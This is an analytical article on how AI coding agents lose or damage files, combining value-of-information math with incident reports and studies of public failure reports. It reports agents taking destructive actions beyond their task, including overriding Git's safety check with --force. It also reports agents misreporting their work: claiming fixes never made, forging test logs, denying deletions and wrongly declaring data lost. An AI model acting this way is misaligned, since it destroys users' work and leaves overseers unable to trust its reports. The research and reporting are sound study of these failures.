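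More thought doesn't necessarily settle what to keep. In another of their examples, an agent has room for one of two facts, A or B, and knows only that the chance of a later question about A is between 20 and 80 percent. Compared with keeping B, keeping A could lower or raise the agent's chance of a wrong answer by up to 30 percentage points. To choose, the agent must make a further assumption about what people will ask.

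How often a file is used can be a misleading guide to its worth. Lin and colleagues compare an item that a later task needs 90 percent of the time, with a loss of 1 for an error, and an item that it needs 10 percent of the time, with a loss of 100. The agent can store only one of them directly and has to look up the other by a route that fails half the time. The expected loss is 5 if it stores the common item and 0.45 if it stores the rare one. Old crash logs are like the rare item, since hardly anyone opens them unless something has gone badly wrong.

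### Reading something to find out what it is worth

It was generous to assume that a 1-minute look would settle whether the agent needs the logs. Forty logs of several thousand lines each could take far longer than a minute to read. The agent has to do much of the work of using the logs just to decide whether it can do without them. Buyers of information have a similar problem, because they often can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they already have it.

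Even an agent that reads everything may miss the record that matters. When the disk fills up, it doesn't yet have the theory of the crash that will make that record important, so the record may look routine. Suppose the agent recognises an important log only half the time and never raises a false alarm. Looking first is then worth $1 - 101p$, and it is never the best choice. Clearing the folder blind is better when $p$ is below 1 percent, and leaving the folder alone is better from 1 percent upwards. Making a copy keeps its full value because the agent doesn't have to recognise anything.

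Evidence can also be valuable without containing any part of the answer. Lin and colleagues imagine an archive with $N$ addresses, one of which holds the bit that a later question will ask for. A note of the right address gives no information about whether the bit is 0 or 1, but it cuts the expected number of reads from $(N+1)/2$ to 1. Similarly, if an agent has forty logs and no other way to search them, a line in its notes file that reads "crash input is in `app-0312.log`" avoids opening about twenty of them on average. An agent that judged the notes file by whether it explained the crash would consider it worthless.

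### Copies that may or may not exist

An agent may reasonably assume that someone has a backup. Suppose that assumption is right nine times in ten, and that restoring from the backup takes 1 minute. Clearing the folder without a fresh copy is then worth $2 - 20.9p$, and the threshold for making a copy rises from one in 2,000 to about one in 200. A probable backup therefore justifies being much less careful, but the agent now also has to guess how likely it is that the backup exists.

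Checking for a backup takes additional work. The obvious place to check is the project's Git history, but programmers commonly tell Git to ignore log files, so Git may report no uncommitted changes even if the folder was never saved there. The value of each copy also depends on whether others exist. An agent can safely delete either of two good copies. But if one cleanup deletes the folder because a backup exists, and another deletes the backup because the folder exists, the record is lost even though each decision was sound on the information available.

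### Why planners leave out the look

An ideal agent would make one plan covering every command it might run and every output it might get back. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) explain in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* why no one can do this exactly for large problems. With $|A|$ actions and $|O|$ observations, there are $(|A| \cdot |O|)^d$ distinct histories after $d$ steps. Ten possible commands with ten possible outputs each give $10^{40}$ histories after twenty steps. A planner that ignores the outputs has only $10^{20}$ command sequences to consider, but it can't choose a later command based on what an earlier one showed.

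Laouar and colleagues propose a planner that skips observations only at points where they would add less than a chosen fraction to the expected reward. They prove that the total loss grows at most in proportion to that fraction. The planner still has to estimate the value of information to determine where it can skip observations.

Other common shortcuts remove that value altogether. A method called QMDP assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, and as Arora and colleagues describe it, a related method called hindsight optimisation assumes that nothing can change the uncertainty. Both choose the action

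$$a = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s)\,\max_\pi Q^{\pi}(s, a).$$

For each possible state $s$, the planner computes the value of taking action $a$ and following the best policy $\pi$ if the state were known, then averages these values, weighted by its belief. An agent that knows the state never needs to look, so looking never scores higher than the other actions.

Arora and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Take an action that only provides information, which an agent that knew the state would never choose. If the value of the information is greater than the cost $c$ of the action, planners of this kind fall short of the best policy by at least

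$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) - c.$$

In their version of the tiger problem, opening the right door gives a reward of 100 and opening the wrong door gives nothing. Listening subtracts 1 from the reward and always reveals where the tiger is. The planner opens a door at once and gets 50 on average, but it would get 99 if it listened first.

If $p$ is 0.9 percent for the log folder and the agent must decide now, the planner clears the folder without opening a log, for an expected gain of 0.2 minutes. Looking first would have had an expected gain of 0.98 minutes. If the planner can wait, it may instead postpone the deletion, again without opening a log, because it expects the answer to arrive by itself.

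Language models don't run QMDP, so the theorem doesn't show that they neglect to look. Experiments would have to test that. But the theorem does suggest one way they could have learned to do so. Arora and colleagues point out that a program trained to imitate a planner that knows the state also learns not to gather information. Much of the text that language models learn from records the commands of programmers who knew their own projects. A programmer who types `rm -rf logs/old` without opening the folder may remember what is in it. A model that imitates the programmer issues the command just as confidently, but without that memory.

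### The price of a way back

Lin and colleagues work through a small case in which the harm from losing a record can be calculated exactly. An agent looks after three linked projects. Quince has a finished implementation with probability 1/2, and Rue has a valid audit receipt with probability 1/2. The third project, Verbena, can release its product only if both exist. The agent has to decide correctly about all three projects. The penalty for a mistake is 1/4 on Quince or Rue and 1/2 on Verbena.

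With no records, the agent is wrong half the time about Quince and half the time about Rue. For Verbena, it does best by never releasing, which is wrong a quarter of the time. Each project adds an expected loss of 1/8, for a total of 3/8. With the full history the loss is zero, so the history is worth 3/8.

Now suppose the agent saved Quince's status but not Rue's receipt. It gets Quince right, but it has to guess on Rue, and it can't be sure about Verbena when Quince is finished. The missing receipt leaves it with an expected loss of 1/4. Quince's status alone is worth 1/8, and by symmetry so is the receipt alone. But the receipt is worth 1/4 when the agent also has Quince's status, because the release depends on both. An agent that valued each record separately would underrate whichever one it deleted first.

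An agent may also fail to use valuable information that it has kept in memory. Lin and colleagues describe a reader that defaults to treating everything as unfinished whenever either record is missing. With Quince's status in memory, its loss is 3/8, the same as with no memory, even though the saved record would have let it get Quince right.

They then put a price on keeping a route back to the receipt, such as an archive and a note of where the receipt is. The net value of a route is

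$$V_{\text{path}} = E\big[\max(G - c,\ 0)\big] - c_0,$$

where $c_0$ is the cost of keeping the route, $c$ is the cost of using it, and $G$ is how much using it would reduce the expected loss. The agent pays $c$ only if it turns out to be worth paying, so this is the quasi-option value with the costs written in. For the log folder, $c_0$ is 0.1, $c$ is 1, and $G$ is 200 with probability $p$ and otherwise zero. The formula gives $199p - 0.1$, which is positive above the same threshold of one in 2,000.

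In the three-project case, keeping the route adds 1/32 to the agent's loss, and reading the receipt adds 1/4. Reading is worthwhile only when Quince is finished, since otherwise Verbena can't release anyway. An agent that reads only then has a total expected loss of 7/32, compared with 8/32 if it had no route. An agent that reads every time has an expected loss of 9/32, so it would have been better off without the archive.

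If a read fails with probability $q$, trying it when Quince is finished is worthwhile if $q$ is below 1/3, but keeping the route in the first place is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 1/6. An agent should therefore require a backup to be more reliable when deciding whether to set one up than when deciding whether to try one that already exists. These fractions depend on the invented prices, but the two thresholds differ whenever keeping a route costs something.

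### Reasons not to look or copy every time

Most deletions are harmless, so an agent that copied every temporary file before removing it would mostly keep files it didn't need. The time spent on precautions also adds up. Suppose an agent makes a thousand deletions like the one in the log folder, with a $p$ of 0.1 percent. Looking before each one takes 1,000 minutes in total and prevents, on average, one loss of 200 minutes. Copying takes 100 minutes in total, which is worthwhile, but at a $p$ of 0.01 percent it would take more time than it saved.

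Reading also fills the agent's context, and more text doesn't always produce better answers. Lin and colleagues tested two models on LoCoMo, a set of 1,986 questions about long conversations. They gave each model either the whole conversation or a short set of notes with a few passages found by search. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.538 with the whole conversation and 0.590 with the notes and passages. DeepSeek Flash scored 0.535 and 0.552, and the whole conversation took about fifteen times as much input.

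The deficit came from questions that the conversation didn't answer, where the right response was to say so. Both models did slightly better on the answerable questions when they had the whole conversation, and they also did better with it overall on LongMemEval-S, another test of this kind. So reading everything can help an agent find a fact but make it worse at recognising that one is missing.

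Saving a copy of the evidence is difficult here because the disk is full, and storing it elsewhere requires a place the agent has permission to use. When space is limited, keeping one thing can also displace another. Lin and colleagues account for this by subtracting the value of whatever the recovery route displaces, so the agent has to estimate that value too.

Sometimes the agent must not keep a copy. The logs in the example contain customer records, and privacy law can require their removal. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in many circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data, and it requires organisations not to keep such data in identifiable form longer than they need it. If a user asks an agent to erase a customer's records and the agent quietly saves them elsewhere first, it defeats the purpose of the request, even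 if saving them takes little time. The agent can still check that it is deleting the right files, or ask the user whether the crash investigation needs a version with the personal details removed.

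## Incident reports of agents that noticed a loss and agents that did not

The log folder example is invented. Evidence about real losses comes mostly from users, who describe them on forums and bug trackers and sometimes attach the commands and logs. A few reports are detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent saw after each command and who first realised that something was missing. It later turned out that nothing had been lost in the best-known of these cases.

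### Gemini CLI, July 2025

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that runs in a terminal. According to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*, which excerpts a report from the news site Mashable, Gupta is not a developer and was experimenting with "vibe coding", which means having an AI write software from plain-language requests. He asked the agent to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder called `anuraag_xyz project`. Published accounts of the session, on a Windows computer, give these steps:

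1. The agent replied that it couldn't rename the folder it was in, and proposed creating the new folder and moving everything there.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should have created the new folder next to the old one, and took the command to have worked.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. On Windows this moves the files but leaves subfolders behind, so the agent then moved the subfolders separately.
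4. It listed the old folder.
5. Gupta looked for the new folder on his desktop, couldn't find it, and asked the agent to undo the move. The agent searched several times and found nothing.

The agent did check its work in step 4. Vanlightly reports in *Remediation* that it saw no files in the old folder and declared that stage complete. But the old folder would have been empty whether the files had arrived in the new one, overwritten each other or gone somewhere else. Listing the new folder would have distinguished these outcomes. According to WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), Gupta faulted the agent for never checking that `mkdir` had created anything.

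After its searches failed, the agent told Gupta that it had lost his data and that the failure was irreversible. Gupta later published his explanation that the `mkdir` command had failed. When a destination folder doesn't exist, he wrote, the Windows `move` command renames the file to the folder's name, so each file had replaced the one before and only the last survived. The press repeated this, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still records that the moves overwrote all but one file.

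The files were intact. Gupta later replied on GitHub that he had searched more thoroughly and found them in `C:\`, the top folder of the drive, and he apologised for the alarm. The last comment in a copy of the Hacker News discussion, on the site frontpage, quotes his reply.

Other comments in that discussion gave reasons to doubt that the files had been overwritten. If each file had replaced the last, one file with the new folder's name should have remained, but the agent's listings showed none. One commenter reported that Windows refuses to move several files to a folder that doesn't exist, and another reported that it creates the folder. These reports conflict, but neither behaviour would overwrite anything. Several readers looked up the Microsoft manual page that Gupta had cited and didn't find the renaming rule there. Gupta had warned in his post that he had "almost zero knowledge" of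 the Windows commands and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

Nobody in the discussion established how the files got to `C:\`. One commenter guessed that `mkdir` had succeeded and that `..` pointed somewhere other than the agent assumed, so it is uncertain whether even the first step, creating the folder, failed.

The agent still lost track of a user's files without noticing, and the user found out first. It then made the opposite mistake by announcing as a fact that the files had been destroyed. Its harness didn't let it search outside the project folder, as the agent mentioned in its apology, so it could not have looked in `C:\`. Failing to find files in one small part of a disk is weak evidence that they no longer exist.

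### Google Antigravity, 2026

_Z11, in *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a loss that did reach the disk. Antigravity is Google's code editor with a built-in agent, and the agent was reorganising the source code of some firmware, the software inside a hardware device. To make the same edit in many files, it ran a Python command equivalent to this for each one:

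`open(path, "w").write(transform(open(path, "r").read()))`

In this line, Python runs `open(path, "w")` first, because it needs a file to write to before it can call `write`. Opening a file in write mode empties it, as D'Aprano's "hello world" example showed. Python then opens the same file for reading, gets an empty string, transforms it and writes the result back. A programmer is likely to read the line from the inside out instead, as opening the file, reading it, transforming the text and writing the result.

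The command ran on about 54 source files and left many of them containing only a newline character. Git's comparison with the last commit showed roughly 6,000 deleted lines. No part of the command fails, because Python can read an empty file and write a newline without error.

The agent had reported a successful build, meaning the compiler had turned the source code into a working program. _Z11 points out that this build ran before the destructive command. In the log folder example, the tests ran after the deletion, so a pass could have been slightly informative. Here the result couldn't depend on the damage. But "build succeeded" was still in the agent's context when the script finished, and nothing would have marked it as out of date.

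A second build would very probably have revealed the loss. A compiler needs the definitions in a project's header files and the functions in its source files, so dozens of blank files would have caused errors. The agent had already run one build and could have run another.

_Z11 doesn't say who discovered the damage or how. When the user then tried the editor's Undo button, it was silent too, with no visible effect and no error message. Restoring the files from Git brought back the last commit but lost the work done since.

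Someone replied on the forum that they couldn't reproduce the problem, and asked for the prompt, the version and any logs. It remains unclear why the agent wrote such a line and how often it does so, but anyone with Python can test whether the line empties files.

### Cursor, March 2026

An agent can also lose work through a command it never ran. Razumovskiy (2026), in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reports such a case from a session of about two and a half hours in the Cursor editor. The agent had changed dozens of files, and nobody had committed the changes. Then something ran `git stash`, which puts uncommitted changes into separate storage and returns the files to the last commit. Razumovskiy's logs from the evening of 28 March show the order of events:

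- 22:04:42. The agent starts on a new request, to find out why a plot isn't appearing. It reads and searches code but edits nothing.
- 22:05:07. A routine check by the editor's Git extension finds modified files.
- 22:05:10. Git stores the changes to 45 files, with 641 added lines and 183 deleted ones.
- 22:05:11. Git resets the files to the last commit.
- 22:05:12. The next routine check finds no modified files.
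- 22:05:16. The agent finishes its turn.

The agent then kept working with the old versions. Every file it opened existed and contained sensible code, but the code was several hours out of date. A list of the files changed by the agent's own commands would not have helped, because its commands hadn't changed any files in that half minute.

Razumovskiy notes that compaction had removed the earlier changes from the agent's context, so the same work was missing from both the disk and the context. An agent that remembered rewriting a function would have had reason for concern on finding the old version. Without that memory, the remaining code and the remaining summary could be consistent with each other.

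Razumovskiy tested whether compaction also triggered the stash. He changed 13 files and filled the context to 175,000 of its 200,000 tokens. Cursor summarised the conversation, and no stash appeared. This suggests that compaction doesn't always cause the problem, but one trial can't rule out that it sometimes does.

Cursor's staff replied that the editor's checkpoints, which let users return to an earlier state, don't use Git. They called the event an apparent bug of a kind they were already investigating. The logs in the report don't show which program ran the commands, so the staff's explanation is probable but unproven.

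The changes were recoverable because Git still had the commit behind the stash, although somebody had since deleted the stash's entry. The agent found that commit when Razumovskiy passed on the staff's questions. It also worked out the timeline above by comparing the editor's logs with Git's. The agent could evidently detect the loss and date it to the second once somebody told it to look, but nothing during the session had given it a reason to look.

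Razumovskiy's remedy was a standing instruction to run `git stash list` in every new chat and to refuse to write any code while a stash exists. The stated reason is that new edits on top of the old files could make the stored changes impossible to restore. With this instruction, the agent checks for a stash even when it hasn't noticed anything wrong, but it also has to stop work whenever a programmer has stashed something on purpose.

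### Claude Code, September 2026

In the fourth case, the agent told the user about the loss. According to TechRadar's *I broke something*, a developer was using Anthropic's Claude Code to repair software for analysing historical stock-options data. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well. The eleventh involved rebuilding a test environment, a copy of the project that the agent could safely experiment on.

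This copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to a folder somewhere else, in this case in the live project. When the agent cleared out the old test environment, the cleanup followed the junctions and deleted the live project's files too. In less than two minutes, it removed about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project.

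When a live file is reached through a junction, its path starts inside the test environment. A list of the deleted paths might therefore have looked correct to the agent, since every file would seem to be in the folder it was supposed to clear.

The agent nevertheless sent the message "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something." Neither TechRadar nor Cross (2026) reports which command or output made it realise this. Cross, who retells the incident in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, calls the account unverified. The original post is no longer on Reddit.

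The agent may have noticed the loss when it continued the job. It still had to make a fresh copy of the test environment, apply the repairs and run tests, and those steps would soon have needed the deleted files. A Git command could also have revealed the loss. The deletion destroyed the file contents stored in the project's Git repository but left its index, which lists the project's files by name, so almost any Git command would have reported thousands of missing files or failed outright. The cleanup may also have printed a total, and 55,550 would have surprised an agent that expected 7,300. These are guesses, and the agent may have noticed in some other way.

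The size of the loss would have made it easier to notice in any case. If half of a project's files are gone and an agent tries to read ten at random, the chance that all ten still exist is about 0.1 percent. If only one file in 10,000 is gone, the chance is 99.9 percent. An agent is therefore far more likely to discover by accident that a whole project has been destroyed than that one crash log is missing.

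The CyberSec Guru, a security blog, describes another Claude Code agent that noticed a loss, this time while it was still happening. The agent had started a deletion script in the background. As files disappeared, it reportedly recognised that something was wrong and tried to kill the process, but the script ran for four minutes. Recovery software later listed the file names, but the contents read as zeros because the drive had already erased them. The account doesn't make clear what the agent saw, and the blog is less reliable than TechRadar.

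### Whether a later step needed the lost files

In theory, the first sign of a silent deletion often comes when a later step tries to read what was deleted. The four main cases fit this reasonably well.

| Case | Who is reported to have seen the problem first | Whether a later step needed the missing contents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | The user | Only when the user asked for the files back |
| Antigravity | Not reported | None reported, since the build ran earlier |
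| Cursor | The user | Yes, but old versions opened in their place |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | The agent | Probably, to rebuild the test environment |

The Cursor case shows that trying to read the lost contents isn't enough for an agent to notice the loss. The read must also fail, or return something that conflicts with what the agent remembers. The Claude Code case would be the best support for the theory if the report included what the agent had read, but it doesn't. It also differs from the Gemini case in that the loss was enormous and the model was more than a year newer, so the agent may have been better at checking its work in general.

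Some agents notice a loss without trying to use what they lost. A commenter in the frontpage copy of the discussion quotes a transcript in which Claude set out to remove one unused function and deleted the whole file, `src/main.rs`. Its next message began "Oops! I made a mistake." Nobody had intervened, and it hadn't tried to open the file, but its context contained both the plan to remove a function and the mismatched command that deleted the file. It restored the file with an undo command, which worked only because the commenter had told it to save a version after every command. An agent can catch this kind of slip by comparing its commands with its plan, but that wouldn't help the agent in the log folder example, which deleted what it meant to delete.

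An agent may also know about a deletion and misjudge it. On the blog of Mergify, a software company, a developer describes asking Claude to clean up 29 worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to one Git repository. Git normally refuses to remove a worktree with uncommitted changes, so a successful removal is good evidence that the folder held no unsaved work. The agent had used the option `--force`, which overrides this check, to remove the first worktree, whose folder was already gone. It then used the same option in a loop over all the others. Those removals would succeed whether or not the folders held unsaved work, so the agent lost its only informative signal about what it was deleting.

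Claude then reassured the developer that the branches still existed and that only the working folders were gone. This was true, but the branches held only the last commits, and the half-finished features had been in the folders. The developer saw the loss immediately because they knew what the folders contained. Claude reported the deletion accurately but misjudged what had been lost.

In another example from the Hacker News discussion, GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, mangled a file in a failed edit. It said it would delete the file and recreate it from memory, but after the deletion it didn't have enough of the original in its context to do so. The agent knew before deleting the file that it would need the contents in the next step, but it was wrong about how much of them it could still see. The commenter doesn't say whether it admitted the gap or filled it with invented code.

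People get some warnings that an agent doesn't. The newsletter spikelab's author glanced at a code editor and saw an unusually large number on its source-control icon. Git was listing all 876 files in the workspace as untracked. The files were still on disk, but a commit had dropped nearly all of them from Git's current record of the project. The editor showed the number automatically, whereas an agent normally sees such a count only if it runs the command that prints it. When the author asked Claude to investigate, it started with the commit history and soon found the commit responsible.

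### Which losses become reports

All of these accounts became public because someone noticed a problem and wrote about it. If an agent deletes a log that would have explained a crash, and the user never learns that the log existed, nobody reports the loss. People also rarely report a mistake that the agent catches and repairs in the next step. The deleted `main.rs` became public only as an aside in an argument about a different incident. Published cases therefore leave out unnoticed losses and quickly repaired ones, and even a study of 290 public reports can't correct for that when estimating how often agents are unaware.

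Large losses and dramatic apologies also attract more attention. Landymore's *Google’s AI Deletes User’s Entire Hard Drive, Issues Groveling Apology* covers a Reddit user's claim that Antigravity wiped a drive. An agent that quietly overwrote a configuration file would be less likely to make the news, though this might happen much more often.

Incident reports often omit the agent's commands and messages. Cross writes that William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude on 4 November 2026 to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. Baude came back from lunch to find that Claude had deleted a current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law. He restored them from Dropbox, which keeps old versions of files. Cross doesn't report the commands Claude ran or anything it wrote about the deletion. Claude may have finished without noticing, or it may have left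 a message that Baude read after lunch, so the case can't be counted as either a noticed or an unnoticed loss.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

An agent's account of its own mistake is no more certain to be accurate than its report of success, although an admission of fault is tempting to believe. Gemini described files as lost when they were still on the same drive. In July 2025, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and told the user that recovery was impossible, but the user then recovered the data.

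An agent can also contradict itself when explaining a loss. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent that said it had "accidentally" run a command that deleted an entire web application. In the next sentence, the agent said that a command running for more than 16 minutes "went rogue". It's unclear whether the agent gave a bad command or the command did something it shouldn't have, because the quoted message leaves out the full command and its target folder.

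Commenters in the frontpage copy argue about whether it is useful to ask an agent "why did you do that?" One says the answer only imitates how a person might reply. Another suggests writing a fake history of actions the model never took, then asking the model to explain them. This commenter says the model will offer reasons, such as having wanted to see whether the user was paying attention. This isn't a controlled experiment, but if a model explains actions it never took as fluently as its real ones, fluency can't show that an explanation is true.

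A third commenter replies that a model can still read its context, which may contain output that the user's screen hides, and can spot a failed command or a result cut off by the harness faster than a person can. That is a fair reason to ask the model what happened, but it supports only part of a typical explanation. Gemini wrote that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that it had misinterpreted the moves as successful. The first statement was a guess about the disk, which someone could check. The second was about what the model had believed several steps earlier, and the transcript shows how the model interpreted the commands and their output only if the model wrote that down at the time.

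The Cursor agent's investigation is more credible because the agent gave times, commit identifiers and log entries that Cursor's engineers could check against their own records. The standing instruction that resulted from the episode is less reliable because it attributes these stashes to Cursor's checkpoint system, although the staff had already explained that checkpoints don't use Git. Whenever an agent following the instruction finds a stash, it will tell the user as fact that the checkpoint system created it.

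## A study of 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files and recorded, where they could, how the agent reacted. Where the reaction was known, 68 percent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21 percent recognised the harm, and 11 percent gave a false account of what had happened.

### How the researchers built the collection

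The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues, where users report a program's faults. The others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database (11), a public catalogue of security flaws. They cover 13 harnesses, led by Claude Code with 97 reports and Codex with 61. A popular harness with a busy public issue tracker will collect more complaints, so these counts don't show which harnesses are safer.

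Zhong and colleagues excluded repeat reports of the same event. They also excluded cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action and the agent had performed it correctly. For example, the study would exclude a case in which a user told an agent to delete the old logs and they contained the only copy of the crashing record. The agent in the log folder example chose the deletion itself, so a report about it could qualify.

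The researchers then sorted the reports into 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 exploits with a demonstrated working attack, and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated effect. One of the weaknesses is a request for readable warnings on destructive commands. The figures on damage and reactions cover only the 207 incidents and exploits.

People and an AI agent shared the labelling. The researchers read 100 reports by hand and wrote a definition for each label. The agent then applied these definitions to the same 100 reports as a check, and proposed labels for the remaining 190. The researchers reviewed its proposals and adjusted the definitions as they went. They give no rate of agreement between independent labellers, so it is hard to tell how often a second team would have chosen different labels. A reviewer who starts from a proposed label may also be inclined to accept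 it.

### Reactions, awareness and recovery

An earlier version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues gives the number of known cases behind each set of shares.

| Question | Known cases | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do wrong? | 207 | Wrote 44%, deleted 39%, read or leaked secrets 17% |
| How did the agent react? | 152 | Carried on 68%, recognised the harm 21%, gave a false account 11% |
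| When did the user notice? | 201 | At once 83%, later 10%, attack meant to stay hidden 8% |
| Could anyone undo it? | 180 | Easily 31%, with effort 29%, only partly 17%, not at all 23% |

In whole cases, about 103 agents carried on, 32 recognised the harm and 17 gave a false account.

Unwanted writes are the most common kind of damage in the collection, ahead of deletions. An agent is unlikely to discover this damage by accident, because an overwritten or emptied file still opens without an error.

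Shell commands caused 65 percent of the damage. Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot track the changes an agent makes with their built-in tools but not those it makes through the shell. In 22 of the 290 reports, nobody had a record from which to check or reverse the changes.

Users were much better than agents at noticing the damage. About 167 users noticed at once, while about 103 agents carried on as if there were no damage. Since there are only 207 cases, both must have happened in at least 60 or so of them. Users often know what the project should contain, as the developer with the deleted worktrees did. But the 83 percent figure partly reflects who files reports, because a user who never notices a loss doesn't report it.

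Some users found out late because the damage looked like progress. Zhong and colleagues point out that a deletion may go unnoticed when it also removes errors. For example, if an agent deletes a faulty function and the only test that called it, the test run shows no errors.

The false accounts include one agent's claim to have fixed every bug when it had fixed none. In another report, an agent deleted the specification it was working from and then denied knowing about the file. The denial could have been an honest mistake if compaction had removed the deletion command from the agent's context, but the agent had reason to know better if the command was still there.

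### How much weight the 68 percent can bear

The agent's reaction is unknown in 55 of the 207 cases. The share of agents that carried on would be 76 percent if all 55 did and 50 percent if none did.

Leaks and attacks complicate the figure further. When an agent leaks a password, the file is still there, so the agent has no missing evidence to notice. And a demonstrated attack often works only because the agent carries on. If the agent carried on in all 49 of these exploits, then agents did so in only 54 of the other 103 cases with a known reaction, or 52 percent. Excluding attacks probably lowers the figure by less than this, but Zhong and colleagues don't give the reactions separately for accidents and attacks.

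A larger catalogue shows how much the mix of record types can matter. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events and marks those in which someone suffered real harm. Harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from security disclosures and research demonstrations, and in 179 of the other 202. The overall share of 38 percent therefore mostly reflects how many of each kind the catalogue contains. In a narrower group of 336 records, leaving out one prolific security website raised the share from 24 to 31 percent. Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, but they warn that none of their counts can be used to estimate how often agents fail.

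Public reports also over-represent striking failures, which could bias the results in either direction. If agents carry on after half of their losses, and users report those losses twice as often as the others because an agent's obliviousness annoys them, then agents would carry on in 67 percent of reported losses. If agents carry on after 90 percent of their losses, but users report those only a quarter as often because they seldom find out, the share would be 69 percent, and the study's results are consistent with both scenarios.

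### An agent that couldn't know and an agent that ignored a sign

The figure in the earlier version of the paper labels these agents "unaware", while YoloFS's *Study breakdown*, on the project's website, uses "overlooked". The text of the paper describes them as continuing as if nothing went wrong. Of the three descriptions, this is the only one that a reader of a report can observe. It applies both to an agent whose script silently emptied a file and to one that read "No such file" and created a blank replacement.

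Zhong and colleagues attribute 130 of the 290 reports to a wrong action by the model. The model pursued the wrong objective in 76 of these, widened the task in 50, and used a wrong command or path in 27, with some reports counted more than once. Only the last group clearly involves commands that did something the agent didn't expect. In many of the other cases, the agent probably knew what it was deleting and misjudged whether it should.

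In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method, rebuilding 96 reported incidents on isolated computers and running five models on them. When a model caused harm, they went back to its first harmful step and had it choose that step again five times. They repeated this with one change to the context at a time, such as adding a warning that named the hazard. Of 208 harmful sessions, they classed 53 as cases where the agent had never seen the hazard, because a warning at least halved the harm whether it came early or just before the step. In 42 others, the model usually caused the harm even when warned just before the step. Two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accounted for 37 of those 42.

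A warning can also help an agent that has seen a sign of danger and overlooked it. In a separate check of 164 harmful sessions by two models, Wang and colleagues found that 64 agents had read output showing the hazard before they acted. None of the 164 named it as a danger. One sign was a list of zero-byte placeholders, which Apple's iCloud leaves on a computer for documents it stores online. In a case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent copied such placeholders and deleted the originals, destroying 110 legal documents. In the rebuilt version of what appears to be the same case, Claude Code and Codex each made the mistake in all three runs.

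These tests concern the moment before the harm. Wang and colleagues also read the final messages that agents wrote afterward. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, did so in 18 of 49. An omission doesn't show whether the agent knew about the harm. Researchers could help settle this with the same kind of rerun, starting just after a loss and telling the agent in some runs what had gone missing. An agent that reported the loss only when told about it would probably have been unaware of it.

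### Larger and newer counts

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched 16,586 GitHub issues about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. They found 134 destructive operations and 170 cases of data loss. In 86 cases the agent claimed without support to have done something, and in 53 it forged evidence such as a test log. A case can have several labels, so between 16 and 25 percent of the failures involved one or both kinds of false report. The 11 percent in the smaller study is somewhat lower, but it covers only cases with a known reaction, and the two collections probably overlap because both draw on Claude Code's issue tracker.

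Al Hasan and Biswas's labelling is easier to trust because two annotators labelled test sets of 30 and 39 issues without help and agreed almost perfectly with the first author. Al Hasan and Biswas also state that "deception" and "fabrication" describe what an agent wrote, not its intent. The same caution should apply to Zhong and colleagues' label "lied".

The newer catalogue by Wang and colleagues covers incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. It has 199 eligible incidents, of which 72 caused harm in ordinary use, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 of the 72. Before selecting the incidents, Wang and colleagues checked 253 records against the most detailed sources they could open. They corrected 76 records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name, and found that 2 conflicted with the sources. According to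 one headline, an AI agent had deleted a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Wiped drives stand out in public reports but are evidently a small part of the trouble agents cause in everyday work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, using a language model to find the points where a developer corrected the agent or objected. It found 16,118 such episodes. In 90.5 percent of them, the agent wasted the developer's effort and lost some of their trust but did no irreversible damage to a system. The agent misreported its own work in 22.6 percent of the episodes, for example by declaring success too early.

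But Tang and colleagues count a failure only if the developer objects to it in the conversation, so their method also misses the losses that matter most here, such as a deleted log that the developer never learns about. Their severity labels are rough too, since the language model agreed with the human experts' final labels in only 64 percent of a sample.

### What a better count would need

A better count would start with sessions that weren't chosen because something went wrong. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of 635,886 sessions by GitHub's cloud agents in 40,565 public repositories, with every prompt and command recorded whether or not the work succeeded. A researcher could identify the destructive steps, draw a random sample, and check whether a later step needed what the agent had removed. This would also count harmless deletions, which can't be counted from complaints.

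Cloud agents on public repositories differ from an agent on someone's laptop, though, where much of the reported damage is to personal files and unsaved work. A command log also omits changes that a command made without printing anything. The count would need a separate record of disk changes, such as the one kept by the filesystem that Zhong and colleagues built.

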